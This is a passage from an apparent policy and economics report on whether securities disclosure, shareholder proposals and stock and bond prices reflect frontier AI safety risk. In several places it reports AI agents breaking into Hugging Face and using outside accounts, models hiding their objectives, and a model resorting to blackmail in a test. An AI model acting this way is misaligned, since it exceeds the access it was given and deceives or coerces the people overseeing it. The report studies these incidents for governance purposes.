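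The amendment is good evidence for the view that existing disclosure works. No rule mentions AI that speeds up AI research, but Anthropic told investors about it 17 days before its shares began trading. Investors could have asked what the extra rules would require, how much they would cost and whether they could delay a release. But they first had to find the sentence in an amendment that also added a full quarter of financial results, including an operating loss of $567 million, and Rijo's headline was about the loss.

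Anthropic said less about what it would sacrifice for safety. It acknowledged that its success depends on having the most capable models, and that their abilities might outpace its safeguards. The clearest example of caution that cost the company something is its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could damage its reputation however the courts decide it, and could lead customers to delay purchases. Investors can try to estimate that cost, but a promise to delay a dangerous model is much harder to value unless the company says how long it would wait and how much revenue it would give up.

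### Candid, understated or silent

Mills calls the prospectus "unusually candid", and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes its disclosures as unusually exhaustive. Both descriptions are fair compared with other companies' filings, since few companies tell investors that their product may be learning to hide its objectives.

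But Anthropic also had a legal reason to warn about every risk it could think of. American courts often dismiss a lawsuit over an optimistic forecast if the company gave a specific warning about what later went wrong. Congress strengthened this protection in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so a company selling shares for the first time has to rely on the older doctrine that judges developed. This incentive makes the number of warnings a poor measure of candour, though the warnings may still be sincere.

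Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understated the danger. He writes that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly presents alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. In his view, Anthropic wanted credit for its mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, so it also played down how much profit it would give up for safety. If he is right about the last point, investors should worry that they bought shares in a company more willing to sacrifice profits than it let on.

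Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence and makes a similar complaint about the company's public statements. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), which he posted on the day the shares began trading, describes a television interview in September. Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject and came closest to an answer when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". That phrase is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 10% to 25%. An investor would find the prospectus more alarming than the interview, which is some evidence that legal liability makes companies more frank.

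The prospectus's understatement comes more from emphasis than from missing facts. It contains the main admissions: models that hide their objectives, tests that may be getting worse, break-ins, and safety research done by the models themselves. But it doesn't include the judgement Hubinger gave in public seven weeks earlier, that the company doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence. The nearest equivalent in the press accounts is a warning, quoted by Ortutay, that progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". This is weaker because it gives investors a possible future problem, while Hubinger described where the company stands today.

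Chakravorti has a different complaint, that the prospectus counts harm to the public only as a possible cost to Anthropic. The incident study partly supports him. He says Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI only in passing, and that danger belongs to a group of risk types for which other companies' filings missed 55–64% of incidents. But Anthropic did warn that AI could concentrate power and wealth, "erode trust, harm society" and destabilise relations between countries. Other companies' filings missed 95% of incidents involving concentration of power. Anthropic went further than its peers here, but a company can pass the study's test by writing very little, since Anthropic's one sentence would count as disclosure of that risk in any future incident.

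### Reporting incidents on Form 8-K

Annual and quarterly reports are a slow way to learn about a misbehaving AI model. In 2025, Ilan Strauss, Tim O'Reilly and colleagues at the Social Science Research Council's AI Disclosures Project published *Governing AI through SEC Disclosure*. Allmendinger and colleagues cite it as proposing that companies report AI incidents on Form 8-K, which listed companies use to announce major events between regular reports.

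The precedent is the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rules, which require a company to report an incident within four business days of judging it material. The company has to describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. It can leave out technical details that would interfere with its response, and it must amend the filing when it learns important facts it didn't have at first.

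If a similar rule had covered AI incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026, and each lab had judged its incidents material as soon as it found them, neither would have had to announce anything sooner than it did. OpenAI had firm evidence on Monday 20 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so its deadline would have been Friday 24 July. It told the public on 21 July. Anthropic had found its incidents by Friday 24 July, so its deadline would have been Thursday 30 July, the day it published.

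The rule would have helped more with the later corrections. OpenAI would have had to correct its filing when it learned that the agents had used accounts on four outside services, and again when it learned that its explanation of their motives was wrong. Investors would have found both corrections in the same place as the original announcement, with legal liability attached. Instead, one came out after a press report and the other in a long technical document.

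Materiality is the biggest obstacle. Alphabet earns more than $100 billion a year, so an AI incident that cost it $500 million would reduce its annual profit by less than half a percent, and its lawyers could reasonably decide not to report it. A near miss costs nothing, even if it shows that a lab can't contain its models. Companies can already report AI incidents voluntarily on Form 8-K or its foreign equivalent, but Allmendinger and colleagues found that they had done so for only 27 of the 1,901 incidents.

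The SEC could avoid this problem by naming the events that require a report. Form 8-K already works this way for some events, such as a change of auditor, which a company must report whether or not it thinks investors will care. A closer comparison is mining, where since 2010 listed companies have had to file a Form 8-K when a safety inspector orders workers out of a mine because of imminent danger, and to include their safety records in their regular reports. Research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues found that injuries fell after the safety records went into financial filings, even though the government already published the same records online. An AI rule could similarly require a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission. But the government already knows when a mine is cleared, because its own inspector gives the order, whereas usually only the lab would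 know that its model had broken in.

A company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to look less hard. Anthropic discovered its incidents because it chose to search its old test runs. If every discovery had meant a securities filing and perhaps a lawsuit, some of its lawyers might have advised against the search. A reporting rule would work better alongside a duty to test and keep records, but securities law is poorly suited to impose that duty.

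The cybersecurity rule has also drawn complaints. Some companies used the new heading to report incidents they hadn't judged material, and in May 2024 a senior SEC official asked them to use a different one so that investors could tell which incidents were material. In 2025 several banking associations asked the SEC to repeal the requirement, arguing among other things that criminals used it to pressure their victims. An AI rule would be harder to apply, since people broadly agree on what a data breach is but not on when a model's odd behaviour becomes an incident. The current SEC has declined to write rules for AI, so the proposal is unlikely to be adopted soon.

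Form 8-K would also not cover OpenAI while it stays private. California's 2025 law on frontier AI does cover private labs, which normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. However, the state keeps individual reports confidential, and the law counts a loss of control over a model as an incident only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have qualified on that ground.

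## How shareholders have voted on AI proposals

Shareholders who think a company says too little about AI can put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. At US companies, AI proposals averaged about 8% support in the first half of 2026, and none passed. These results are weak evidence of how much investors care about AI safety, because founders control most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta, and the proposals have mostly concerned data, energy and jobs.

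### How a proposal reaches a vote

The SEC's Rule 14a-8 requires a listed company to print shareholders' proposals in its proxy statement, the document it sends out before the annual meeting. Small investors can use the rule if they have held at least $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one, according to *Shareholder Proposals in Proxy Statements*, a guide by the law firm Carpenter Wellington. The proposal and its supporting argument together can't exceed 500 words.

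A company can exclude a shareholder proposal on any of 13 substantive grounds, but it must tell the SEC why. The best-known ground covers "ordinary business", which the law leaves to managers, although proposals that raise significant policy issues have generally been exempt from it since 1976. Until recently, a company would also ask SEC staff for a no-action letter, which said that they would not recommend enforcement if the company excluded the proposal. These letters are not binding, but in practice they largely determined which proposals reached a vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026).

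A company's board usually recommends voting against a shareholder proposal, and proxy advisers make their own recommendations. Because large fund managers face hundreds of proposals a year, many apply a standard policy instead of studying each one. This puts AI proposals at a disadvantage, because the largest US managers' policies don't mention AI.

Almost all proposals are requests, because the SEC believes state law generally doesn't let shareholders order a board to act. A company can legally ignore even a majority vote. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of proposals that won majorities between 1997 and 2004. After 2002, companies carried out more than 40% of them, nearly double the earlier rate. By then, pension funds had begun campaigning against directors who ignored such votes.

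Shareholder proposals that are voted down sometimes also lead to change. In 1970 activists put two proposals to General Motors' shareholders, one on adding directors and one on the company's social responsibilities, and neither received 3% of the vote. Within months, the company had appointed its first African-American director and set up board committees on environmental and social matters, probably more because of the publicity than the vote.

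A company can refuse a shareholder proposal for three years after a similar one won less than 5% of the vote at its first vote in five years, less than 15% at its second or less than 25% at its third. The SEC's reason, quoted in Haynes Boone's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Modernize Shareholder Proposal Rule*, is that companies shouldn't repeatedly bear the cost of proposals with little prospect of broad support.

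### What the AI proposals asked for

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta receive most of the AI proposals that go to a vote in the United States. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that average support at the three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

| Subject | Company | Request | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and climate | Amazon | Report on how AI and data centres affect its emissions targets | 18.4% |
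| Energy and climate | Alphabet | Similar report | 7.4% |
| Energy and climate | Meta | Similar report | 6.9% |
| Data | Alphabet | Report on the risks of using outside data unethically or improperly in AI | 12.3% |
| Data | Meta | Same report | 10.2% |
| Privacy | Meta | Assess how its AI chatbots affect data protection | 6.6% |
| Board oversight | Alphabet | Make the audit committee formally responsible for AI | 3.7% |
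| Jobs | Amazon | Create an AI advisory council focused on workers | 0.001% |

Most of the fall in average support in 2026 came from a different mix of proposals rather than from investors changing their minds. Three of these proposals had also gone to a vote in 2025, when Amazon's climate proposal won 20.1% and the data proposals won 12.4% at Alphabet and 9.9% at Meta. Average support for those three fell by only half a percentage point, while the average for all AI proposals fell by more than two.

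One extremely low result also pulls down the average. The proposal for an advisory council at Amazon won about 0.001% of the vote, while even unpopular proposals usually get a few tenths of a percent. This may have more to do with how the proposal came to a vote than with what shareholders thought of it.

None of these proposals was about losing control of an AI system or about an AI catastrophe, and the same seems to be true of other AI proposals. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Mishra) includes a list of subjects compiled by ISS, among them board oversight, water, child safety, misinformation, targeted advertising and weapons development. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Tonello, 2026) reports that the Conference Board counted 24 AI proposals for 2026. Seven concerned the environment, six concerned board oversight, and the others covered data security,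 jobs, military uses, misinformation and bias.

The proposals on weapons and military uses come closest to catastrophic misuse. A board committee responsible for AI could also look at frontier safety, but Alphabet's shareholders weren't voting on whether it should. Neither list describes every proposal in full, and companies left four of the 24 off the ballot in 2026, so a shareholder may have raised loss of control in a proposal that never reached a vote. On the available evidence, though, low support for AI proposals is weak evidence of how investors would vote on frontier safety.

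### Counting the votes without the founders

Mark Zuckerberg controls 60.8% of the votes at Meta, and Alphabet's two founders control 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet, because their shares carry ten votes each. At each company, the founders own less than 20% of the economic value. Measuring independent support for a proposal, meaning support among other investors, requires excluding the founders' votes.

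Dividing the official result by the share of votes the founders don't control gives a rough estimate of support among other shareholders. For the data proposal, the estimate is 26% at both Meta (10.2 ÷ 39.2) and Alphabet (12.3 ÷ 47.1). This assumes that the founders voted all their shares against the proposal, which is very likely because both boards opposed it. It also assumes that all other shareholders voted, but some did not.

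Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the actual counts, 503.7 million votes for the data proposal and 4,446.9 million against. *Meta AGM Results*, a post in the newsletter Mr. CorpGov, subtracts Zuckerberg's 3,418.9 million votes from those against, leaving 1,028.1 million. Independent support was therefore 503.7 ÷ (503.7 + 1,028.1), or 32.9%. The figure exceeds 26% because other shareholders used only about 70% of their votes, which raised Zuckerberg's share of the votes for and against to 69%. If Alphabet's outside shareholders also used 70% of theirs, independent support there was about 32%.

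| Proposal at Meta, May 2026 | Official result | Without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| AI data | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Climate commitments | 6.9% | 22.3% |
| AI chatbots and data protection | 6.6% | 21.3% |

Even if every voting shareholder except Zuckerberg had backed a proposal, it would officially have received only 31% support. His votes also make it harder to resubmit a proposal, because they count in the result that determines whether it can return to the ballot. Shareholders have now voted on the data proposal twice at Meta and twice at Alphabet, and it fell short of 15% at both companies. Either company could therefore refuse a similar proposal for the next three years, even though about a third of independent votes supported the data proposal.

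Meta's filing shows that the proposal on executive pay won about 27% of the vote. UAO Research (2026), an AI-assisted briefing for large investors, mistakenly attributed that result to an AI governance proposal and took it as a sign of rising support.

Majority Action also excludes controlling holders' votes. It reports in *AI Stewardship in Motion* that eight of the 18 AI proposals voted on in 2025 won more than 20% independent support, and five of those won more than 30%. These figures are consistent with an official average of about 10%, since a 9.9% result at Meta can mean independent support of more than 30%. But ten of the 18 won 20% or less even after the adjustment, so controlling holders' votes explain only part of the low support.

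### Microsoft and other companies

Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its results need no such adjustment. At its latest annual meeting, on 5 December 2025, support was 13.4% for a proposal on AI data, 8.8% for one on its AI tools for oil and gas producers, and 0.7% for one on censorship by generative AI (Microsoft, 2025). The next meeting is on 8 December 2026.

The result on AI data is well below the 33% independent support for the proposal of the same name at Meta. Outside shareholders at Meta may be more worried about how the company uses data, given its history with privacy. Some may also have voted for the proposal to protest Zuckerberg's control, knowing that it couldn't pass. The Meta result is therefore a poor guide to how much support the same proposal would win at a company without a founder in control.

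Two broader proposals at Microsoft won more support. One on data centres in countries with poor human rights records received 27.5% of the vote, and one on how well Microsoft checks for human rights abuses received 26.3%. GeekWire notes that the proposals followed a summer of protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology.

Microsoft shareholders will vote again on 8 December on the second proposal, which concerns whether customers, including armed forces, are misusing the company's AI and cloud services. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the proposal's sponsors hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million last year. The group also quotes a nun whose congregation filed a proposal at Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armies and police forces. She says 56% of the votes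 from investors other than insiders supported an assessment of the company's effects on human rights. That figure comes from the proposal's supporters, but it is far higher than the support any AI proposal has won at Meta or Alphabet.

IBM's shareholders gave a proposal on AI bias 2.4% of the vote in April 2026. Walmart's shareholders rejected a proposal for a report on AI and workers' well-being (Reuters, *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report*, 2026). Shopify's shareholders voted down a proposal on responsible AI that the Canadian company's board called a "solution in search of a problem" (McLauchlan, *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*, 2026).

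The newly listed labs have no comparable voting record. Someone who bought $25,000 of Anthropic shares in the November 2026 offering can't meet the one-year holding requirement for filing a proposal until November 2027, and the founders would still outvote every other shareholder with their special share. OpenAI has no public shareholders who could file a proposal.

### When the SEC stopped reviewing exclusions

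On 17 November 2025, SEC staff said they would stop giving their views on most companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals. Deloitte's *SEC Releases Statement Related to Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2025) says the reasons included a shortage of time and staff after a long government shutdown. A company could still get a letter of no objection by stating that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, but the staff didn't check whether it did.

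The change seems to have reduced the number of proposals that reached a vote at Amazon. The company asked to exclude 12 proposals in 2025. The staff agreed on five, sponsors withdrew three and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon sought to exclude seven, and none reached a vote. If a third of them had, as in 2025, shareholders would have voted on about two more proposals. By the Conference Board's count, companies omitted only four AI proposals across the whole market, so at least three of Amazon's seven probably weren't about AI.

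Alphabet sought one exclusion, as it had in 2025, and Meta sought none. Among the 3,000 or so large US companies that Tonello covers, exclusion requests fell from 42% of all proposals to 26%. A company that excludes a proposal without a staff decision to rely on is more likely to be sued. Shareholders filed six lawsuits over exclusions. Patterson, Harrison and Kalb (2026), in *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends*, report that a federal court overturned at least one exclusion and that many of the other disputes ended in settlements.

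They also found that many companies seemed to let proposals go to a vote when they expected little support for them. This could have lowered average support in 2026 by putting more unpopular proposals on the ballot, even if no investor voted differently than before.

ESG Dive reported that in July the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said the staff's absence from reviews of exclusion requests had not caused the chaos many feared. A coalition of investors asked the agency that month to restore the reviews, but on 14 August the staff stopped responding to exclusion requests altogether, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026).

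On 16 September the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, arguing that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and intrudes on state law. State law and each company's own rules would then decide whether shareholders could have proposals printed. Holloway (2026) reports that Microsoft has agreed to preserve proposal rights through 2027 whatever the SEC decides. At companies that made no such promise, shareholders might have to pay to contact other shareholders, which few small investors could afford.

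### Why support is low

Indifference is the simplest explanation, and fund managers have a financial reason for it. UAO Research summarises an argument by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst that the manager pays for stewardship while most of the benefit goes to its clients and competitors. If a manager that charges 0.05% a year spends $1 million on a campaign that makes its clients' shares worth $100 million more, its fees rise by only $50,000 a year, whereas voting with the board would cost it almost nothing.

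Meta's investors sometimes voted against the board, however, so indifference can't explain all the results. They gave the data proposal 32.9% support and the proposal for one vote per share 85.2%. At the same meeting, director John Elkann, who had attended fewer than 75% of meetings, won a majority only because of Zuckerberg's votes. He received 44.6% of the other votes.

Glass Lewis thinks that investors judged the proposals on their merits and were reluctant to overrule a board unless the sponsor identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. Tonello's figures support this. Proposals about water, energy, climate and data averaged 10% to 22% support, while proposals for new oversight structures or broader AI governance generally won 0% to 4%. An investor could want Alphabet's board to oversee AI but think that its audit committee already has enough work.

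Support for the data proposal is also evidence that investors read the text. The proposal's sponsor, the National Legal and Policy Center, is a conservative group. Proposals from groups opposed to ESG averaged only 1.7% support in 2026, excluding those on separating the roles of chair and chief executive. The data proposal received several times that share, even with the founders' votes counted.

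Trust in boards is a less convincing explanation at Meta, where outside shareholders voted heavily against the board on pay and voting rights. They might still trust its judgement on AI because they know less about the subject. In *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*, a summary of ISS's findings, Mishra (2026) suggests two other reasons why environmental and social proposals generally get low support. Some investors may find companies' current disclosures sufficient, and others fear a political backlash. An investor who fears a backlash might privately agree with a proposal and still vote against it.

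Investors may also prefer to raise AI in private. Before its 2026 meeting, Meta met with more than 50 shareholders who together held 40% of its shares, and AI was among the subjects, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy filing summary* (2026). But an investor can both talk to a company and vote for a proposal, and a vote often makes the conversation more effective. Private meetings would better explain votes against AI proposals if the investors who cast them could point to something the company had changed because of those meetings.

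US mutual funds must publish how they vote, which could help distinguish between these explanations. A fund that supported the data proposal but opposed the audit committee proposal probably judged each on its merits, while one that opposed every AI proposal without giving reasons was more likely following a default. Published reasons would also help, especially if a fund said which wording it would have supported.

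A better test would be to ask shareholders about frontier safety directly. A proposal at Alphabet could request an annual report on which directors see Google DeepMind's safety test results before a major release and how often DeepMind's models have acted outside the limits of a test. This would answer Glass Lewis's main objection, because the proposal would request information without dictating how the board should organise itself. Alphabet might call product testing ordinary business and leave the proposal out of its proxy statement. If the proposal went to a vote and won 30% of independent votes, it would be hard to attribute the earlier results to shareholder indifference, whereas a result of 3% would make it hard to blame poor drafting.

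Alphabet, Amazon and Meta held their 2026 meetings before the labs disclosed the July incidents. If investors had been relying on boards to keep AI under control, the break-ins gave them a reason to reconsider, and support for AI proposals should rise in 2027. Microsoft's shareholders will vote sooner, on 8 December, but that proposal concerns what customers do with Microsoft's technology, so the result can't show whether investors worry about what the models do on their own.

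## Whether market prices respond to AI safety news

The view that existing disclosure is enough depends on prices reflecting what a few well-informed investors know. Shareholder votes don't show whether this is true, because an investor who is worried about a company can sell its shares instead. Share and bond prices do react to some AI news, but most published studies are about product releases or failures of ordinary AI systems, so they are weak evidence of how prices respond to findings about frontier safety.

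### How an event study works

Economists usually measure the effect of news on a share with an event study. They estimate how the share would have moved on an ordinary day, given what the market did, and subtract this from how it actually moved. The remainder is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = share's return − (a + b × market's return)

Here b is how strongly the share usually follows the market, and a is its average daily return when the market doesn't move. Both typically come from about a year of past prices. Suppose a is 0 and b is 1.3. If the market falls 2%, the share should fall 2.6%. If the share instead falls 5%, its abnormal return is −2.4%.

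That may still be chance. If the standard deviation of the share's daily abnormal returns is about 2 percentage points, an abnormal return of at least 2.4 points, up or down, will occur on almost one day in four. Researchers therefore average over many events, and they would need about 64 similar ones to distinguish an average reaction of half a percentage point from chance. They also often add up the abnormal returns over several days, in case the news leaked early or investors were slow to understand it. A longer window captures more of the reaction but also more unrelated news.

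*How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), from the economics consultancy Brattle, warns that news about one AI company can also distort the comparison with the market by moving the benchmark index. Suppose AI companies make up a fifth of the index and a frightening safety report lowers all their share prices by 5%. The index falls 1% as a result. For an AI company's share with a b of 1.3, the formula counts 1.3 points of the fall as ordinary and gives an abnormal return of −3.7%, although the report caused the whole 5% fall.

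### Why the July 2026 incidents are hard to test

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares in July 2026, when they disclosed break-ins that would otherwise have seemed ideal for such a study. The nearest substitutes are the big companies that own stakes in them, but a loss at a lab barely affects those companies' share prices. Suppose OpenAI was worth $1 trillion and Microsoft $4 trillion. If the Hugging Face break-in had cut OpenAI's value by 5%, Microsoft's stake of about 27% would have lost about $13.5 billion. That is about 0.3% of Microsoft's value, and its shares often move more than that on a day with no news.

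The news also came out in stages over six weeks. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon usually publish quarterly results in late July, and those results move their shares far more than the news does.

Anthropic's shares have traded since November, so later findings will be easier to test. A researcher would need to choose the findings before looking at the prices, note when each became public, and leave out any that coincided with earnings or a product launch. The last condition rules out most system cards, because labs publish them with new models. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, investors learned on the same day that the model was stronger and that it had resorted to blackmail in a test. A rise in the share price of Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic, could have meant either that investors ignored the blackmail or that they cared more about the stronger product.

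### Share prices after AI incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues cite work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that a listed company's share price reacts less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk behind it. Defenders of existing disclosure would expect this, because investors who had read the warning should already have priced in the risk.

The same pattern could arise even if nobody read the warnings. Large technology companies disclose more AI risks than most companies, and a single incident matters less to a company of their size. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing companies of similar size and business that differ only in what they had disclosed.

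*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) found a much larger effect in banking and finance. Five American banks and financial companies that had AI incidents suffered an average abnormal loss of 21.04%, while the financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days. The five firms also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker operating cash flow than firms without incidents.

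With only five firms, one very large loss can account for most of the average. If four shares lost 5% each and the fifth lost 85%, the average loss would be 21%. The firms' finances were also weak, and a bank already in trouble may lose a fifth of its value for reasons unrelated to AI. Banks mostly use AI models developed by other companies, so even a larger study of banks would provide little evidence about how a safety finding affects a lab's value.

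### ChatGPT's release and Sam Altman's dismissal

In a larger study, *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) examined whether investors worry about the harm AI could do through the companies that use it. They studied American shares around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They argue that the release made investors more aware of both the benefits and the dangers of AI, and that the dangers should matter most at companies that manage social risks badly. To measure how well each company managed those risks, they used the ESG scores MSCI had given it before the release. They left out technology companies to focus on firms that use AI rather than develop it.

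From one trading day before the release to ten days after it, the fifth of companies with the lowest ESG scores had abnormal returns of −2.9%, while the highest-scoring fifth gained about 1%. The gap was wider among companies with many AI-skilled workers, jobs that AI could take over and large stores of data. Only the social part of the ESG score mattered, and within it, privacy and data security scores had one of the clearest effects.

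Two further results suggest that fear of rare disasters lay behind the gap. Options that pay out if a share collapses became more expensive for low-scoring companies than for high-scoring ones, but changes in analysts' earnings forecasts didn't depend on the scores. Investors seem to have wanted a higher return for holding the riskier shares, even though they expected much the same profits. Over the next two years, a portfolio that bought low scorers and bet against high scorers gained about 55% among companies with high exposure to AI and about 16% among those with low exposure.

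But ChatGPT's release is a single event, and it coincided with other market news. On the same day, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell signalled that interest rates would rise more slowly, and the S&P 500 gained about 3%. The two-week window ended on the day of a Federal Reserve rate decision. If companies with low ESG scores respond differently to interest rates, some of the gap comes from rates rather than AI. The stronger effect among companies exposed to AI makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Ceccarelli and Wang are also cautious about the two-year portfolio, which drew on only 211 companies and ignored trading costs, and they don't claim to have discovered a new risk factor.

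They repeated the test on Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023, the closest event to a frontier safety event in any of these studies. The dismissal revealed nothing new about what AI could do, and early press reports linked it to disagreements over safety. Over three days, the fifth of companies with the lowest ESG scores did 0.81 percentage points worse than the middle fifth, though that gap could fairly easily be due to chance. The link between ESG scores and returns was again stronger among companies with high exposure to AI, and that result is less likely to be due to chance.

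The timing makes the result hard to interpret. OpenAI announced the dismissal about half an hour before the stock market closed on a Friday, so nearly all trading on the news had to wait until Monday. By then, Microsoft had offered Altman a job. Traders also didn't know yet that an independent review would blame a breakdown in trust, not AI safety. At most, the test suggests that a safety scare at a lab can make investors warier of retailers or manufacturers that use AI carelessly. It doesn't measure how they valued OpenAI itself.

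### AI risk in ten years of newspaper articles

Investors might also respond to AI risk gradually, rather than after a single event. Diversification doesn't protect them from a risk that hits many companies at once, so they should demand a higher average return for holding the shares it hurts most. If they do, economists say the risk is priced.

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, looked for such extra returns. Shen started with 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained both a word for AI and a word for risk. Shen used a statistical model to sort these into 18 topics according to which words tended to appear together. After reading a sample from each topic, Shen kept the 14 that dealt with AI risk often enough, and compared the vocabulary of each topic with the seven risk categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository.

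Only four categories matched any of the topics: privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and social and environmental harm. For each one, Shen measured the daily volume of news, kept the part that earlier news didn't predict, and calculated how strongly each share responded to that part. Shen then tested whether the shares that responded most later earned higher returns.

Misinformation was the only category with a reliable effect. A portfolio that bought the most responsive fifth of shares and bet against the least responsive fifth earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month after adjusting for other known influences on returns. The effect was statistically significant in all 30 versions of a second kind of test, but the portfolio results were weaker. Without the adjustments, the monthly gain was 0.43% and could have been chance, and only 24 of 75 versions of the adjusted result passed even a lenient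 significance test.

The label "misinformation" is misleading, because the measure is based on about a third of one topic, whose articles are mostly about elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms. It peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, the White House's executive order on AI and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which governments agreed to cooperate on AI safety. Shen therefore treats a rise in the measure as good news, because it tends to mean companies have a clearer idea of the rules they will face. On that reading, investors want a higher return from shares that do badly when AI policy is unclear.

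This is plausible for recent years, but Shen found the same effect in the period before ChatGPT. That makes the recent surge of AI news a less likely explanation for the result. It also makes the policy explanation harder to believe, because American companies had little AI regulation to worry about then.

Shen's study can't show whether investors price the risk of unsafe AI systems, because none of its 14 topics matched the MIT repository's category for that risk, which includes unreliable systems and AI that pursues its own goals. The Journal does cover the subject, and one article in Shen's sample is about a "godfather of AI" who still fears human extinction. Such articles were probably too few, or too similar in vocabulary to other AI coverage, for the model to give them their own topic. Angelo Calvello's claim that this risk is unpriced may be right, but the study is not evidence for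 it. A researcher could test the claim with hand-picked safety articles, including those from July 2026.

An alternative is to start with the prices and look for the news afterwards. In *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, Campos-Martins (2024) looked for days between 2004 and 2024 when 15 AI-related shares all moved unusually sharply while the rest of the market did not. Many of these days fell near acquisitions, product launches or new policies, but almost any date is close to some AI announcement. Campos-Martins also concedes that news articles explaining the largest shocks are hard to find. Nvidia, whose chips most labs depend on, hardly responded to the measure, which makes it doubtful that the measure captures AI risk.

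### How shares respond to new models

Investors react more visibly to news about what AI can do than to news about its safety. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) measured growth in AI use with records from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 AI models. They ranked companies by how closely their shares followed that growth. In the five days around the release of a new model by a leading lab, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after adjustment for other influences. Releases by other developers had less effect.

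So some investors follow the leading labs closely enough to trade on a new model within days, but they may not trade as quickly on a safety report. A new model helps them judge which companies might earn more, and many of them can try it themselves. Before trading on a 91-page incident analysis, they would have to decide whether it will change a lab's costs, customers or regulation.

### Interest rates as a measure of hopes and fears about AI

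A share price depends on one company's prospects, whereas interest rates depend on how everyone expects to live in the future. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish use this to argue that bond markets could reveal whether investors expect AI to transform the world. A simplified version of their formula is:

real interest rate = ρ + p + γ × g

The real interest rate is the interest rate after inflation. Impatience, ρ, is how much people prefer having money now to later, and p is the annual chance of human extinction. The variable g is expected growth in consumption per person, and γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer.

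Expecting faster growth raises interest rates because people who think they will be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today. Expecting extinction raises them because people have no reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. In both cases people save less and want to borrow more, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate.

Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 2, growth is 1% and nobody fears extinction. The real interest rate is then 3%. If people come to expect growth of 4%, it rises to 9%. If they instead come to believe in a 2% annual chance of extinction, it rises to 5%. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade works out to at least 1% a year, so if every bond investor agreed with him, long-term real rates should be about a percentage point higher. But half a point of extra expected growth would have the same effect, so no one can tell from a high rate alone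 whether investors expect faster growth or fear extinction. The full theory also includes uncertainty about the future, which lowers the rate because people save more as a precaution.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025; July 2026 version), Andrews and Farboodi tracked the yields on US government bonds, which are the returns investors get by holding them. They compared yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields should have risen if investors took either story about AI seriously. Instead, long-term yields fell on average, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks.

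To check whether this was chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates from the same years. Falls in yields as large as the real ones were rare when they counted the 15 trading days on either side of a release, but less rare when they counted 30. They also divided the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus then brought forward their predicted date for general AI. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner, and did not change significantly around the other 13. The result held when they removed any one release, but it was no longer statistically significant when they removed certain sets of two or three.

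These are large movements in one of the world's biggest markets, and economists disagree about what they mean.

| Explanation | Why yields would fall | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth | People expect to be less well off, so they save more | Expected growth would have had to fall by about 1.5 percentage points a year over the 30 releases |
| Less chance of extinction, or of an age of unlimited plenty | People have more reason to save for the future | The annual chance would have had to fall by about 2.9 percentage points |
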